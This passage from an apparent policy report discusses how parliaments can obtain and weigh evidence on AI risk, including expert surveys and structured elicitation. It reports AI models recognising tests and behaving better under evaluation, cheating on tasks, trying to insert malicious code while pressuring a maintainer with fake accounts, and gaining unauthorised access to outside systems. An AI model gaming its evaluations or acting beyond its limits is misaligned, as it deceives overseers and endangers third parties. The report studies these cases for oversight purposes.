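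That right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where they have to trust METR. But a parliament restricting AI development because of METR's findings would have to act without seeing most of the reasons. The critics of the Kalkar breeder were in a better position because they were studying a reactor that the state had largely paid for and had to license.

Few inquiries could force a company to hand over such evidence. An Enquete commission has no power to compel witnesses or documents, unlike the Bundestag's investigative committees. A British select committee can order people in Britain to appear and provide documents, but the House of Commons has no reliable way to punish a refusal. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before a committee studying disinformation. The committee later obtained internal Facebook documents only because the head of another company, who had copies,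 was visiting London. The United States Congress is in the best position to obtain evidence because the leading companies are American and courts can enforce its subpoenas.

To examine unreleased models properly, an inquiry would need legal powers to:

- obtain a list of a company's strongest models, including internal ones, with the results of its safety tests;
- have independent specialists test those models on secure premises, with the normal safeguards switched off and the models' reasoning visible;
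- hear employees in private and protect them from dismissal or lawsuits;
- publish its conclusions, and state which of them rest on confidential evidence.

Some laws already give officials part of the access they need to test claims about AI risk. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to one that a company uses only in its American offices. California's 2025 law requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the summaries are not public.

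Anthropic's objection to disclosure has some merit, because an inquiry that published details useful to other developers could speed up the technology whose risks it was examining. This justifies restricting who sees the evidence, but not withholding it from parliament altogether. Many parliaments already let a few members examine secret intelligence files and report on them. Members examining AI evidence this way would need technically skilled staff, since a company could otherwise overwhelm them with documents they did not understand.

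### Tests that a model can recognise

AI models often mention in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

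A model can consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it without behaving differently, so the figure does not show that the model deceived its testers. But the institute had very few cases in which the model showed no suspicion, and those were probably the best guide to its ordinary behaviour.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3 percent of real tasks but in only 1 percent of tasks it identifies as tests. If it identifies 96 of 100 tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 1.1 percent, little more than a third of the rate in real tasks. Running more trials of the same kind would make the testers more confident in this figure without correcting it.

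There is some evidence that an AI model can behave differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it could cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the task measured the behaviour of AI agents. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

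Anthropic found similar evidence in its own tests of Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company examined the model's internal activity during safety audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones.

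Specialists may agree on a test result and disagree about what it means. AISI and Anthropic both found the earlier Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests. A committee that heard from only one of them would think the answer was much clearer than the evidence supports.

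Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can be less damaging than it sounds. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was supposed to measure changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the information was correct.

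These findings seem to conflict with peralice's, but they may be compatible. The line that peralice added told the model that it was in a test and roughly what the test was about. If so, the important thing is whether a model can guess the test's purpose. That is still a problem for testers, since a model that guesses correctly can show them good behaviour.

Parliaments have seen a similar problem with car engines. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A European Parliament committee of inquiry found in 2017 that officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. An AI model can also behave better in tests than in use, even if nobody intended it to, because training can reward behaviour that merely looks good in tests. The solution for cars was to measure emissions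 on real roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but AI companies alone hold most of the data needed for this.

Outside testers can also ask a company how it trained a model and whether it knows of any reason to distrust the test results. METR did this with GPT-5 in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of such questions increased METR's confidence in its measurements, and that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped to rule out deliberate underperformance. Reviewing a model's reasoning may not work for much longer, since AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. At a hearing, members could ask how often a model suspected it was being tested and how its behaviour differed when it did. If a company has not measured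 that difference, a low reported rate of bad behaviour in its model deserves less trust.

### Disagreement without an accident record

Smaller AI failures are now on record. During cyber security tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026), which ran the tests, called this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

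Anthropic's search for these cases shows how incomplete such a record can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth, which was seven months old, after collecting more transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without the outside review, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for longer.

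Such incidents help engineers find weak points and show that models sometimes act outside their limits. The incidents provide much less evidence about how likely a model is to escape human control permanently, because in these cases people eventually noticed and could stop the model. Parliaments still depend on expert judgement for the most serious risks, and several surveys have tried to measure that judgement.

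Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about the direction of the field. Severin Field tried to find out why specialists disagreed about catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, regularly asks a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for predictions.

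| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Median of 5 percent for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power; the mean was about three times as high |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 people, mostly AI researchers | 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI |
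| Field, 2025 | 111 AI professionals | 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| LEAP, 2025 | 339 specialists in computing, industry, economics and policy | The median member expected AI's impact by 2040 to resemble that of electricity or the car |

A witness could use this table to argue that most specialists are worried, or that most of them doubt AGI is near. Both claims would be partly right, because the surveys used different questions. The average also leaves out most of the disagreement. In Grace's survey, more than a third of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while many others put the chance close to zero. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and nobody knows whether the others were more or less worried.

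Expert opinion can also become outdated. The AAAI survey took place before most of the results of 2025 and 2026. In 2025, LEAP's median member gave AI about a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. About a year later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

Field's results suggest one reason for the disagreement. His respondents fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. This does not prove them wrong, because people who already find an idea plausible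 are more likely to study it.

More discussion doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them experienced forecasters. After weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. The two groups disagreed much less about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics mostly thought that extremely powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that people would have time to respond. This helps a parliament because it shifts the argument from whether AI could ever be dangerous to how quickly it will develop.

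### Structured elicitation and international reports

Structured expert elicitation is a method for collecting such judgements in a way that others can check. Nuclear engineers have used versions of it for decades, and GRS's questionnaire to 18 specialists about the Kalkar breeder was a simple form. A thorough version has five steps:

1. The organisers define an event exactly, with a date, such as "by the end of 2028, an AI system copies itself to outside computers and its developer cannot shut it down for a week" (an invented example).
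2. Each expert privately estimates the probability and gives a range.
3. The organisers show everyone the estimates and the reasons for them, without names.
4. The experts discuss the differences and then revise their estimates privately.
5. The organisers report the whole spread, and sometimes give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

Keeping the estimates private reduces the influence of famous or forceful experts and lets any expert change an answer without embarrassment. At an ordinary hearing, witnesses speak one after another and have a strong incentive to defend what they said first.

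The last and most difficult step is combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. The average is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is only 1.4 percent. An inquiry that printed one combined number could make the risk look seven times larger or smaller by its choice of method, and few readers would notice. It should print both estimates and explain why they differ.

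Weighting experts by their record also works less well for AI than for reactor components. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Mollick mentioned to the human rights committee, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among the best general forecasters and 3 percent among AI specialists. When the organisers checked the participants' short-term predictions in 2025, the more accurate participants were not systematically more or less worried about the long term. A committee therefore cannot settle the question by finding out who has been right so far, but it can still ask experts for several predictions that can be checked before it reports.

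Most parliaments could not organise such an exercise often, but they can use international reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in full in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. About 100 specialists contributed to each edition, with advice from representatives of some 30 countries and several international organisations. The report summarises published research, explains where specialists disagree and makes no policy recommendations. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's time horizons are one of the report's key references.

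Such a report can save a committee from deciding which two professors represent a whole field, much as the international ozone panel did for the Bundestag's atmosphere commission. But it can fall behind events, as other inquiries do. OpenAI announced a much stronger model in December 2024, after the authors had finished the first edition, and Bengio had to add a note about it. Shorter updates followed in October and November 2025 because a yearly report was too slow. The authors also rely mainly on published work, so they cannot say much about models that companies keep private.

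In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The panel is to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do, and it covers only non-military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, which could make it harder for the panel to obtain information from American companies. Small countries may benefit most from the panel, since few have an institute that can test AI models.

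### Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

When there are no accidents to study, people turn to comparisons. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an influential essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Factories had begun installing electric motors by the 1890s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly for similar reasons. Hospitals and banks have to change how they work, regulators have to approve new uses, and people learn from small failures along the way.

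On this view, there will be time to correct mistakes, and parliaments should make society more resilient instead of banning a superintelligence that may never exist. METR's results on judgement give this view some support. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. History also provides good support, since people have often expected new technologies to change everything within a few years.

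Critics reply that electricity never tried to avoid being switched off and could not design a better power station. They add that slow adoption by hospitals protects no one if the danger starts inside an AI company. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025, describes such a case. In it, a company uses AI mainly to do AI research, so progress accelerates long before most of the economy has adapted. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has already doubled in speed makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, though it does not show that the acceleration will continue.

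The comparison with electricity is therefore more convincing for jobs and productivity than for loss of control. Other comparisons can mislead in the opposite direction. Yampolskiy told the human rights committee to regulate AI like weapons of mass destruction, but nuclear weapons require rare materials that inspectors can count and have no everyday uses in schools and offices. A committee can test any such analogy by asking which features the two technologies share and whether the conclusion depends on those features.

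In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and several colleagues from the two camps published a joint article on what they agreed about. They accepted that existing AI was still a normal technology, but that it would stop being one if companies soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can do. They still disagreed, mainly about whether and when that would happen, but they could say what kind of evidence would change their minds.
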